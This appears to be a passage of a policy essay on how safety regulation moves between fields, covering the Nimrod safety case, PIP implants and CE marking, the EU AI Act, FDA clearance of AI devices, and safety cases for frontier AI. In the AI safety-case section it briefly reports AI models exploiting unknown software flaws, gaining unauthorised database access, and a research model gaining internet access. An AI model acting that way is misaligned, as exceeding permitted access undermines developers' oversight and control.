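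The aircraft's age made the work harder. A designer who finds a hot pipe next to a fuel tank on a drawing can move it fairly cheaply. By 2004 the alternatives were to modify an old fleet the air force needed for operations or to find a reason to accept the risk. Haddon-Cave endorsed the view of two safety engineers at the University of York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that reconstructing the case a designer should have written decades earlier does more harm than good. They advised looking instead for the hazards in the aircraft as its crews now flew and maintained it.

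Haddon-Cave thought that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the Nimrod accident, so the accident does not prove that safety cases don't work. But he found similar problems across military safety cases. They tended to be long and obscure, to be written by outside consultants, and to give trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. One of his criticisms applies to the method itself, because people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons to think so and may never ask what could bring it down.

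Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the method but renaming the document a "risk case", defined as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". The services and their regulator would write it themselves, with aircrew and maintenance staff playing a major part. Each aircraft type would have a single short risk case for its whole life, backed by a single risk register. He also asked for an independent authority to oversee military airworthiness.

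In a speech marking 25 years since Piper Alpha, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave reported that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, and he praised the new Military Aviation Authority. However, Feakins and colleagues write that the ministry reviewed and rejected "risk cases", his new name for safety cases.

### Infusion pumps and hospitals

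The keypad fault in the worked example occurred in some real infusion pumps, whose software read a single key press as several. Between 2005 and 2009 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, including deaths. In draft guidance in 2010, finalised in 2014, the FDA recommended that manufacturers include an assurance case, its name for a safety case, when applying to sell a new pump.

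Safety cases were more likely to work for infusion pumps than for the Nimrod. A pump is a single product with a known design, the FDA had thousands of incident reports showing how pumps fail, and it could keep a new pump off the market. Manufacturers also wrote the safety case while they could still change the design. It is hard to measure how much the safety cases helped patients, because the FDA asked for other improvements in the same period, including more testing of how nurses used the pumps.

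Hospitals are a harder setting for safety cases. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016), Mark Sujan and colleagues reviewed their use in six British industries: aviation, cars, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. They thought safety cases might help hospitals look for dangers before anyone was hurt, but concluded that hospitals would do better to use them to set out risks than to prove to a regulator that care was acceptably safe. Safety management was less mature in health care than in the six industries, and even in those industries safety cases had sometimes become a box-ticking exercise.

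Their caution seems right, because a ward has no engineering drawing, its staff change with every shift, and its patients arrive with different illnesses. But the recommendation has a drawback. An offshore company had to satisfy an inspector before it could operate, while a hospital that writes down its risks for its own use faces no such test, so the benefit depends on whether its managers are willing to spend money on reducing those risks.

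### Arguing that an AI model is safe

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, one of the first detailed proposals for using safety cases in AI. Feakins and colleagues point out that it introduced the safety case as a method already used in six British industries, citing the review by Sujan and colleagues. That review does describe six such industries, but it also advised healthcare, where safety management is weaker, against using safety cases as proof for a regulator. Safety management at AI developers is more like that of hospitals than that of nuclear operators.

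The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases part of its research programme in 2024. Much of the early work used an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe to release because it is not capable of causing serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) sketches one that names several dangerous capabilities and asks for evidence that the model has none of them. The paper offers the sketch as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

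*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024) works out the inability argument for cyberattacks. A developer first lists the ways its model could contribute to serious harm, for instance by helping an unskilled attacker. It then picks test tasks that stand in for each one and decides how to run the tests, including which tools the model gets. If the model fails the tasks, the developer concludes that the model cannot do the harm.

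The argument is weakest where it infers a model's real-world abilities from a test. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, and a real attacker may do better. The argument also no longer holds once a more capable model passes the tests. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records that AI models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards would stop an attacker, or that the model would not attempt an attack by itself, and both claims are harder to establish than a failed test.

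Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have borrowed the name and general idea of a safety case but left out much of the method. They argue that an aerospace engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that testing is only one part of the case for its safety. Many AI safety cases start with a finished model and rely on the absence of bad results. Feakins and colleagues recommend that developers start before training, logging each hazard and what they did about it. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, this record would cover the choice of training data, the later training to refuse requests, the safeguards on the model's use and the monitoring after release.

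This fairly describes what was lost when safety cases moved to AI, and it fits Dolowitz and Marsh's category of incomplete transfer. But restoring the missing steps would not bring AI safety cases up to the aerospace standard. An engine maker can predict from long experience how much a design decision will reduce failures. AI developers have much less evidence about which training decisions prevent which kinds of harm, so even a full record of careful decisions could leave a reviewer unsure whether they worked.

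OpenAI has moved some way towards this broader approach. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The paper's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Eight days earlier, such an incident had led OpenAI to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

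OpenAI calls the full safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In September it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages of a model's life: containment in isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after public release. A developer that kept the evidence from each stage would be less likely to write its safety case long after the important decisions, as happened with the Nimrod.

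### What the AI laboratories lack

An offshore engineer can trace a gas leak through a drawing and check every joint in a pipe. An AI developer sets up the training process, but the model's internal workings form during training, and nobody can yet tell from them everything the model might do. The developer therefore can't show that it has found all the hazards.

There are also few records of how AI systems fail. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, attribute the safe running of existing reactors to decades of trial and error, shared information, trained operators, close regulation and models of how reactors fail. They doubt that traditional safety cases can provide enough certainty for nuclear uses of AI. Even a good record of one AI model's failures is only a limited guide to how its successor will fail, because the successor may have new abilities.

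A regulator is the most obvious thing missing, and the one governments could provide soonest. The UK institute's staff have the expertise to question a safety case, but AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, lets companies design their own risk practices and publish the evidence for them, which government bodies can then check. A company does not need the state to accept its argument before releasing a model. Under the April 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has been revising since August 2026, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. This is closer to the Ministry of Defence approving its own aircraft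 than to the Health and Safety Executive approving an oil platform.

One answer from proponents is that a safety case suits a new technology because the developer chooses the argument, so a regulator can ask for one before anyone knows enough to write detailed standards. The nuclear precedent gives this some support. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety cases to 1965, only nine years after Britain's first full-scale nuclear power station opened, so the industry can't have had much of a record by then. But Parliament had already created a licensing system for commercial reactors in 1959, so a regulator could refuse a licence before the industry had good failure data. AI companies are writing safety cases without such a regulator or good failure data.

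Another answer is to bring in outside reviewers now. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and publication. This is more than QinetiQ did for the Nimrod, and the right to publish gives the assessors some influence, though not the power to stop a release.

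People also disagree about whether writing a safety case improves anyone's thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply holds for a case that people keep revising, but Haddon-Cave found something close to Greenblatt's worry in practice, with people writing towards a conclusion they already held.

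As a partial fix, Clymer and colleagues proposed that a second team write a "risk case" arguing that the model is dangerous, and that the regulator compare it with the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has already rejected risk cases. That objection seems to confuse two proposals, because Haddon-Cave wanted the risk case to replace the safety case, while Clymer and colleagues want it to challenge the safety case. A rival team would at least have had a reason to read BAE's reports and look at the hazards still marked "open". It would also need a regulator to hear its argument, and neither Britain nor California yet requires AI companies to persuade a regulator before releasing a model.

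## The European CE mark, from toys and machines to implants and AI

A company that writes a safety case must argue for itself that its product is safe. Under the European Union's product rules, it can usually follow a published standard instead, then put the letters CE on the product to declare that it meets EU law. No authority issues the mark. European governments adopted this method in 1985 for goods such as toys and machines. EU legislators extended it to medical devices in the early 1990s and, through the AI Act in 2024, to software that can affect fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

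### From a legal requirement to a CE mark

Until 1985 the European Community tried to write the technical details of each product into its laws. Governments had to agree unanimously, and a single law could take a decade. The "New Approach" limited the laws to essential requirements and left the details to standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

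EU toy law bans parts that a child under three could swallow or inhale. A harmonised standard turns this into a test with a cylinder about 32 millimetres wide, which stands in for a small child's throat. If a loose part fits entirely inside, the toy fails.

Private organisations, chiefly CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical goods), write these standards. Many of the experts on their committees work for manufacturers. The Commission requests a standard, reviews the finished text and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities must presume that a product made to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then prove another way that its product meets those requirements.

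Most makers of toys and machines assess their own products. For more dangerous goods, the manufacturer also needs a certificate from a notified body, a testing or auditing organisation authorised by a national government. The manufacturer pays the notified body and can choose one in any EU country. A product with the CE mark can be sold throughout the EU. National market surveillance authorities check goods in shops and warehouses and can order recalls. In 2008 the EU reorganised this system as the New Legislative Framework, which tightened the supervision of notified bodies and gave legislators a standard set of assessment procedures, ranging from self-assessment to outside approval of a company's whole quality system.

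Toys suit the method well. A part either fits inside the test cylinder or it doesn't, and the toy sold in the shop is the same as the one tested in the laboratory. Inspectors still find plenty of dangerous toys, but they can use the same test to prove that a toy is dangerous.

### The PIP breast implants

Directives of 1990 and 1993 brought medical devices into the system and sorted them by risk. For an implant, a notified body had to approve the manufacturer's quality system and, if the implant was in the highest class, its design file. No public authority had to approve the implant before surgeons could use it.

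Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made silicone breast implants. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. The design file specified a medical-grade gel from an American supplier, but from 2001 at the latest, PIP filled many of its implants with a much cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had staff hide the evidence before the auditors came. The auditors read the documents PIP showed them but never tested an implant or looked at the company's business records, which would have shown that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

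French surgeons eventually reported that PIP implants were rupturing unusually often. The French medical regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, found the industrial silicone and took the implants off the market. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide had received them, including about 30,000 in France and 47,000 in Britain. A British government review in 2012 found that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other implants, but found no sign that the gel caused cancer. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

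PIP had gone bankrupt, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, claimed €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the 1993 directive required.

In February 2017, the court held in *Schmitt* that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. If the body had evidence that a device might not comply, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court also held that the directive aimed to protect patients, but that national law determined when a patient could claim damages from a notified body.

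Schmitt lost in Germany later that year, because TÜV Rheinland had been given no reason for suspicion. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women. Both courts applied the same directive to the same auditor's visits to the same factory. Legrand's point that a shared text can mean different things in different legal cultures applies even to this directive, which the EU wrote to make national rules uniform.

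### One criminal firm, or the method

TÜV Rheinland has always presented itself as a victim of the fraud, with some justification. Mas set out to deceive it, and an auditor's job was to check the quality system, not to investigate fraud. A government inspector who announced each visit might also have missed the silicone.

The method also failed in a case where nobody had swapped ingredients. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, began selling its ASR artificial hip in Europe in 2003 with a CE mark. The hip's metal ball and metal socket shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue in many patients. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. In British records, roughly one patient in eight needed a replacement within five years. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip with similar flaws and offered it to notified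 bodies, and one in Slovakia was willing to certify it.

Fraud explains why the wrong gel was in PIP's implants, but the method of auditing files and factories helps explain why it stayed there for so long. Anyone can measure the dangerous part of a toy because it is on the outside, but an implant fails inside the body and may take years to do so, so an auditor learns much less about the risk from a good file and a tidy factory. Notified bodies also competed for manufacturers' fees, and a manufacturer who disliked a strict notified body could go to another.

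### Stricter checks and fewer checkers

The EU replaced its main device directives with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which kept notified bodies but closed the gaps that PIP had used. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. For the riskiest devices, they also compare, where appropriate, the quantity of material a company buys with the number of devices it makes. The regulation also requires more clinical evidence, and experts from the Commission and several countries jointly assess each notified body before it can start work.

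Every notified body had to apply again under the tougher rules, and many gave up or took years to qualify. About 80 had worked under the old directives in the early 2010s, but only 20 had authorisation when the new regulation began to apply in May 2021. These bodies had to recertify old devices as well as assess new ones. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Almost 23,000 certificates under the old directives were still valid. Most were due to expire by May 2024, and the notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new certificates by then.

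Hospitals risked losing devices that had worked safely for years, especially those for rare conditions, which earn manufacturers little. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. The number of notified bodies has since risen to around 50, and the Commission has proposed a further reform of device law. Berkowitz and colleagues had suggested spending on training before a country adopts a foreign law. The EU instead raised the standard for notified bodies before finding out how few could meet it.

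### A hiring tool goes through the procedure

Suppose a company wants to sell a program that reads job applications and scores each applicant. Because the program counts as high-risk, the company has to meet the AI Act's essential requirements. It must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The program has to keep logs, allow a person to oversee it and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The company also needs technical documentation, instructions for employers and a quality management system.

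The company then assesses the hiring tool itself. Unlike PIP, it does not have to satisfy a notified body, because the Act requires outside assessment for only a few of the uses it lists, mainly some biometric systems. The company signs a declaration of conformity, adds a digital CE mark and enters the program in an EU database. After the sale, it must monitor the program's performance and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If it changes the program substantially, it must repeat the assessment. Under the 2026 amendments, these duties start to apply to hiring tools in December 2027.

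An employer who buys the program must follow the instructions, assign someone competent to oversee it and tell applicants that it is in use. Public bodies must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it, but most private employers need not. In *The European Union's AI Settlement*, the Maltese lawyer Gauci compares this assessment with the one in EU data protection law, under which a company that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the regulator before going ahead. This gives the regulator a chance to stop it. The AI Act's assessment doesn't require consultation, and the public body files only a summary.

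A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the program's role in the decision and can complain to a market surveillance authority. But the Act gives individuals no right of redress, according to *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* by the law professors Kaminski and Selbst. To win compensation, the applicant would have to sue under discrimination law, usually without knowing how the program scored anyone else.

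### Almada and Petit on two legal traditions

The AI Act combines two traditions of EU law, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights. Almada and Petit (2025) argue in *The EU AI Act* that this combination can fail because the two traditions are structured differently.

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than law. The New Approach was partly a response to this, since a committee can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can revise a statute. It works when the hazard is stable, and the size of object that can choke a child has not changed since 1985. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of large language models, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models while still negotiating the rest. A company can now rebuild a hiring tool around a new model several times in the period a committee takes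 to produce one standard.

The second theme, the regulatory lens, concerns what a law's categories allow its enforcers to see. Almada and Petit called this part of the problem "a mismatch between means and ends" in an earlier draft, first posted in 2022. Product law deals with a finished thing that has a maker and a purpose, and the AI Act defines risk as engineers usually do, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under that definition, a product can be acceptably safe while some risk remains, and Gauci notes that the Act accepts such "residual risk". Rights work differently, since an employer who unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity cannot defend the decision by saying that its hiring software is fair on average.

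Treating hiring software as a product also leaves out much of how hiring works. Kaminski and Selbst criticise the Act for treating AI systems as products and not as bureaucratic processes. Two employers could use identical software and treat older applicants quite differently if one interviews everyone who scores above 60, while the other interviews the top five and lets a recruiter skim the list.

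The third theme, institutional path dependence, is the tendency of institutions to keep working as they did before. Legislators assigned the work of the AI Act to existing standards committees, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities, or to new ones on the same pattern. These bodies know how to find safety faults in products such as plugs. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) says their experience should help, but it lists the extension from health and safety to fundamental rights among the serious challenges. Money could reduce this problem, because countries can hire equality lawyers. The mismatch in the regulatory lens is harder to fix, because even a well-staffed authority would have to decide what counts as a fair program.

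### Why fairness has no cylinder test

Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for an office job that requires a certificate in new software. Fifty of the younger applicants have it, but only 20 of the older ones do. In both groups, the hiring tool shortlists 80 percent of the people with the certificate and, by mistake, 10 percent of those without it.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
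| With the certificate | 50 | 20 |
| Shortlisted, with the certificate | 40 | 16 |
| Shortlisted by mistake | 5 | 8 |
| Total shortlisted | 45 | 24 |
| Share of the shortlist with the certificate | 89% | 67% |

The tool passes if fairness means equal error rates, but it fails badly if fairness means an equal chance of reaching the shortlist, since older applicants have little more than half the chance of younger ones. It also fails if shortlisted applicants in both groups should be equally likely to have a qualification.

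Better engineering cannot remove the conflict between equal error rates and equal shortlisting rates. If the share of people with the certificate differs between groups, a tool can achieve both only by picking people without the certificate as often as people with it, which would make it useless. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters and how far a tool may fall short of it.

EU discrimination law settles that choice case by case. A rule that puts older people at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer shows that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A court would ask whether the job needs the certificate or whether a week's training would do. The answer may differ between two employers who bought the same program, and the program's maker cannot know it when applying the CE mark.

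A standards committee could still set a numerical limit, such as a maximum gap between groups. Companies would welcome the certainty, but a private committee would then settle a question that legislators left to judges. A tool that stayed within the limit could also break discrimination law, because the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements of the AI Act.

A procedural standard is more workable. It would require a company to measure several kinds of gap, record its reasons for accepting them and give the results to employers. This would be useful because many companies might otherwise not measure these gaps at all. But it would have the weakness that PIP exposed, because an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for checking bias, as TÜV Rheinland confirmed that PIP had one for buying gel, without learning much about the product.

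### The standards in late 2026

The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, is of this procedural kind. It sets out a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as a clearer way to show conformity and mentioned hiring among the high-risk uses. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

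The standard arrived late. The Commission had requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). CEN and CENELEC then took what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. In October 2026 all the other standards were still in development. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

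The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of the standards. It had asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the AI committee, and the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described standard-setting as a private activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials observe the AI committee but do not draft standards. The Commission cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard matches the law, but it can refuse to give a finished standard legal effect.

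Which company employs an expert matters more when the committee is deciding how thoroughly a company must look for discrimination than when it is measuring the cylinder for a toy. The EU Court of Justice has held since 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, which makes it harder to treat their drafting as a private matter. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. The Commission has separately proposed a new law on standardisation in general. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology.

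### The case for using product law

The EU's legislators had good reasons for their choice. The EU has only the powers that its member countries have given it. It can regulate the single market, and product safety law is its most established way of doing so, but it cannot base a general law on AI on protecting fundamental rights alone. Companies, auditors and courts already knew what a declaration of conformity was. Manufacturers of machines and medical devices containing AI already followed similar procedures, so by the test that Berkowitz and colleagues applied to countries, at least part of the receiving sector was familiar with the law.

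Enforcement was another reason. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the AI Act took a different route from earlier EU digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European office usually leads a cross-border case. For many of the largest technology companies that country is Ireland, and authorities elsewhere have complained for years about slow decisions.

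Product law avoids this bottleneck. If the Spanish authority finds that a hiring tool breaks the rules, it can restrict the tool in Spain and notify the other countries, wherever the company has its office. If neither the Commission nor another authority objects within three months, the measure counts as justified under the Act and the other countries must act on it too. This should make it harder for a company to escape enforcement because one regulator is slow. No authority has used the procedure on a hiring tool yet, because the duties do not apply until 2027.

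The system can also catch a bad product after it goes on sale. The PIP implants were caught this way because surgeons could see the ruptures and knew where to report them. No one is in a similar position with a hiring tool, because noticing a pattern of discrimination requires comparing the scores of many applicants and knowing their age or ethnicity. The Act requires logs, and it lets authorities that protect fundamental rights demand the documentation and ask for tests. Whether they will do so without a complaint depends on their staff and budgets. These checks matter more for hiring tools than they did for implants, because no notified body has examined the hiring tool before it goes on sale.

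Other countries may now copy the AI Act, which would move the method a third time. *Brussels Side-Effect*, written while the Act was still a proposal, predicts that they will, and that the copies will carry over its limited protection of fundamental rights. In the EU, a rejected applicant can still use discrimination and data protection law. In a country that adopted the CE-style procedure without similar laws, the applicant would have much less protection when a declaration of conformity was wrong.

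## Medical device approval and software that keeps changing

In the European system, the manufacturer or a private notified body decides whether a product may carry the CE mark. In the United States, a government agency, the FDA, decides whether most medical devices above low risk may go on sale. Congress created this system in 1976, when devices were things like pacemakers and artificial hips. The FDA has since authorised more than 1,600 devices that contain AI. Some researchers want a similar agency to approve the most capable AI models before anyone can use them.

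### How the FDA reviews a device

The 1976 law sorts devices into three classes. Makers of Class I devices, such as bandages, only have to follow general rules on matters like labelling and registration. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, must also meet special controls for their type, which may include performance tests. Class III covers the riskiest devices, such as heart valves. Their makers usually need premarket approval, which requires evidence, often from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

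Most Class II devices reach the market by a shorter route called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that its own device is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ as long as the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the new device is at least as safe and effective. The FDA then clears the new device, often without a clinical trial. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route, which requires it to show that the device is safe and effective without comparing it to an existing one.

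Under the 510(k) route, the maker of a slightly better thermometer doesn't have to prove again that thermometers work. But each cleared device can become the predicate for another, so a long chain of small differences can lead to a device quite unlike the first. The FDA cleared a version of DePuy's ASR hip this way in 2005. Even a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can serve as a predicate, as Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

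To compare two devices, the FDA needs each to be a definite product with a stated use. If a manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it has to file a new 510(k). That is manageable for a thermometer, which may stay the same for years. But a company may want to retrain an AI program every few months, and each retraining could require another submission. Many companies therefore froze their programs before seeking clearance, so known errors stayed in them longer.

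A frozen program can also become less accurate, because its performance depends on the patients and equipment it is used with. Windecker and colleagues describe population shifts, in which the patients change, and acquisition shifts, in which a hospital replaces or updates its scanners. Neither requires a new 510(k), because the manufacturer has not changed the program.

### The same program at two hospitals

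Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that doctors can read the urgent images first. It detects 96 percent of large collapses but only 60 percent of small ones, which are harder to see. The manufacturer tests it in an emergency department that treats many crash victims, where most collapses are large. It then sells the program to a hospital that mainly sees small collapses, many of them after lung biopsies. With invented figures for 200 patients with a collapsed lung at each hospital, the results are:

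| | Test hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Large collapses | 150 | 50 |
| Small collapses | 50 | 150 |
| Large collapses detected | 144 | 48 |
| Small collapses detected | 30 | 90 |
| Patients missed | 26 | 62 |
| Sensitivity | 87% | 69% |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test detects. It falls by 18 percentage points at the new hospital, although the program is identical and performs as before on each kind of collapse. The new hospital could have predicted this drop if the manufacturer had published separate figures for large and small collapses, but it could have inferred very little from a single overall figure.

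Suppose the manufacturer retrains the program on more small collapses, and it then detects 80 percent of those but only 90 percent of the large ones. At the new hospital, it now detects 165 of the 200 patients, so sensitivity rises to 82.5 percent. At the test hospital, it misses 15 large collapses, up from 6, and large collapses are usually more dangerous. The overall figure there doesn't show this harm, because the program detects 175 patients instead of 174. Someone has to check updates like this one, and they need more than the overall figure to do it.

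Real programs can do much worse than the lung example. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of a program from the health software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of American hospitals had it. The program missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalised patients. Epic had not needed FDA clearance for it, so the failure is evidence about how models perform in new hospitals, not about 510(k).

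### Assessing the company instead of the product

In July 2017 the FDA began piloting a program called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert. Under the plan, the agency would first assess a company's culture of quality by measuring how it designed, tested and maintained software. A company that did well would get a faster review of each product and would monitor the product's performance after sale. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Samsung and Roche.

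Before relying on Pre-Cert, the FDA tested it on software that staff had already reviewed, asking whether an appraisal of the company could have replaced some of the usual documents. Reviewers could work with either a simple statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report on the appraisal, but a medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered. For new products, the FDA planned to compare mock Pre-Cert applications with its ordinary De Novo reviews, which still determined whether the product could be sold.

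The agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law. The pilot had only nine participants because a federal paperwork law requires agencies to get special permission before collecting the same information from ten or more parties. The FDA also had to limit the pilot to De Novo products, and few were available. Any special controls it wrote for one of these products would have applied to every later product that claimed equivalence, including those from companies outside the pilot. The FDA could not make participants provide more information than the law already required. Participants volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare.

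The FDA asked for legislation, but Congress has not created such a programme. Silverman, who once headed the FDA's compliance work on devices, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the idea deserves another try with more support from Congress.

Legal obstacles stopped the pilot before it could show whether well-run companies make safer software, so it is weak evidence against the idea. But there are other reasons to doubt it. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system while the company was filling implants with industrial silicone. Even an honest, careful company could have tested the lung program at an unrepresentative hospital. Appraising a company seems most useful for deciding how closely to check its products, and much less useful as a replacement for checking them.

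### Approving changes in advance

The FDA had more success with the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer specifies the changes it may make later and how it will test them. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. If it accepts both, the manufacturer can make those changes without filing again. The FDA authorised the first such plans in 2020, and in 2022 Congress confirmed its power to do so.

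The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), divides a plan into three parts:

- **The planned modifications.** The manufacturer lists specific changes and states whether they will reach every customer or only some hospitals. For the lung program, it might propose retraining on X-rays from new hospitals to detect more small collapses.
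- **The modification protocol.** This covers where new data will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain the program, which tests a new version must pass, and how users will learn of the update.
- **The impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of several changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

How well the protocol screens out bad updates depends mostly on its tests. Suppose the manufacturer of the lung program promises to release an update only if it detects more small collapses and still detects at least 95 percent of large ones. The retrained version detects 90 percent of large collapses, so it fails and the old version stays in use. The number of test images also matters, because with only 50 large collapses, a fall from 96 to 90 percent is a difference of three patients, which could easily be chance. A plan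 with sensible limits could still let bad updates through if its test set is tiny.

The 2022 law also requires any other company that uses the lung program as its predicate to compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the manufacturer updated later under the plan.

This is a good example of adaptation in Berkowitz and colleagues' sense, because the FDA kept its review but reworked it for a product that changes. But a plan for retraining covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee. The manufacturer cannot use it to turn a program for collapsed lungs into one for pneumonia, since that would be a new use. The plan also doesn't help a hospital whose patients change while the program stays the same, unless someone there measures how often the program is right.

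### The evidence on cleared devices

The FDA's public list had 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, though the agency warns that the list is incomplete. Most of the devices analyse medical images. Of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues examined, 877 came through the 510(k) pathway, 22 through De Novo and two through premarket approval.

There is little public information about how well these devices work. Windecker and colleagues found that a clinical performance study was reported for 505 of the 903 devices. For 218 there was a statement that no study had been done, and for 180 there was no information either way. Of the 505 studies, 12 were randomised trials, 41 followed patients forward in time without randomising them, and 193 used past records. No design was reported for more than half of the 505. Fewer than a third had separate results for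 men and women, and fewer than a quarter had them by age. A hospital would usually lack the figures needed to do the calculation for the lung program.

Looking for stronger evidence, Abulibdeh and colleagues could link 34 of 1,357 devices to registered clinical trials, and only three to trials whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. These counts are probably too low, because the search relied on links in FDA summaries, and Windecker and colleagues had found 53 prospective or randomised studies among a smaller set of devices. Many image-reading programs also don't need a trial that measures deaths to show they are useful, since a manufacturer can compare their findings with those of expert radiologists. But even a generous correction to the counts would leave most devices without such a trial.

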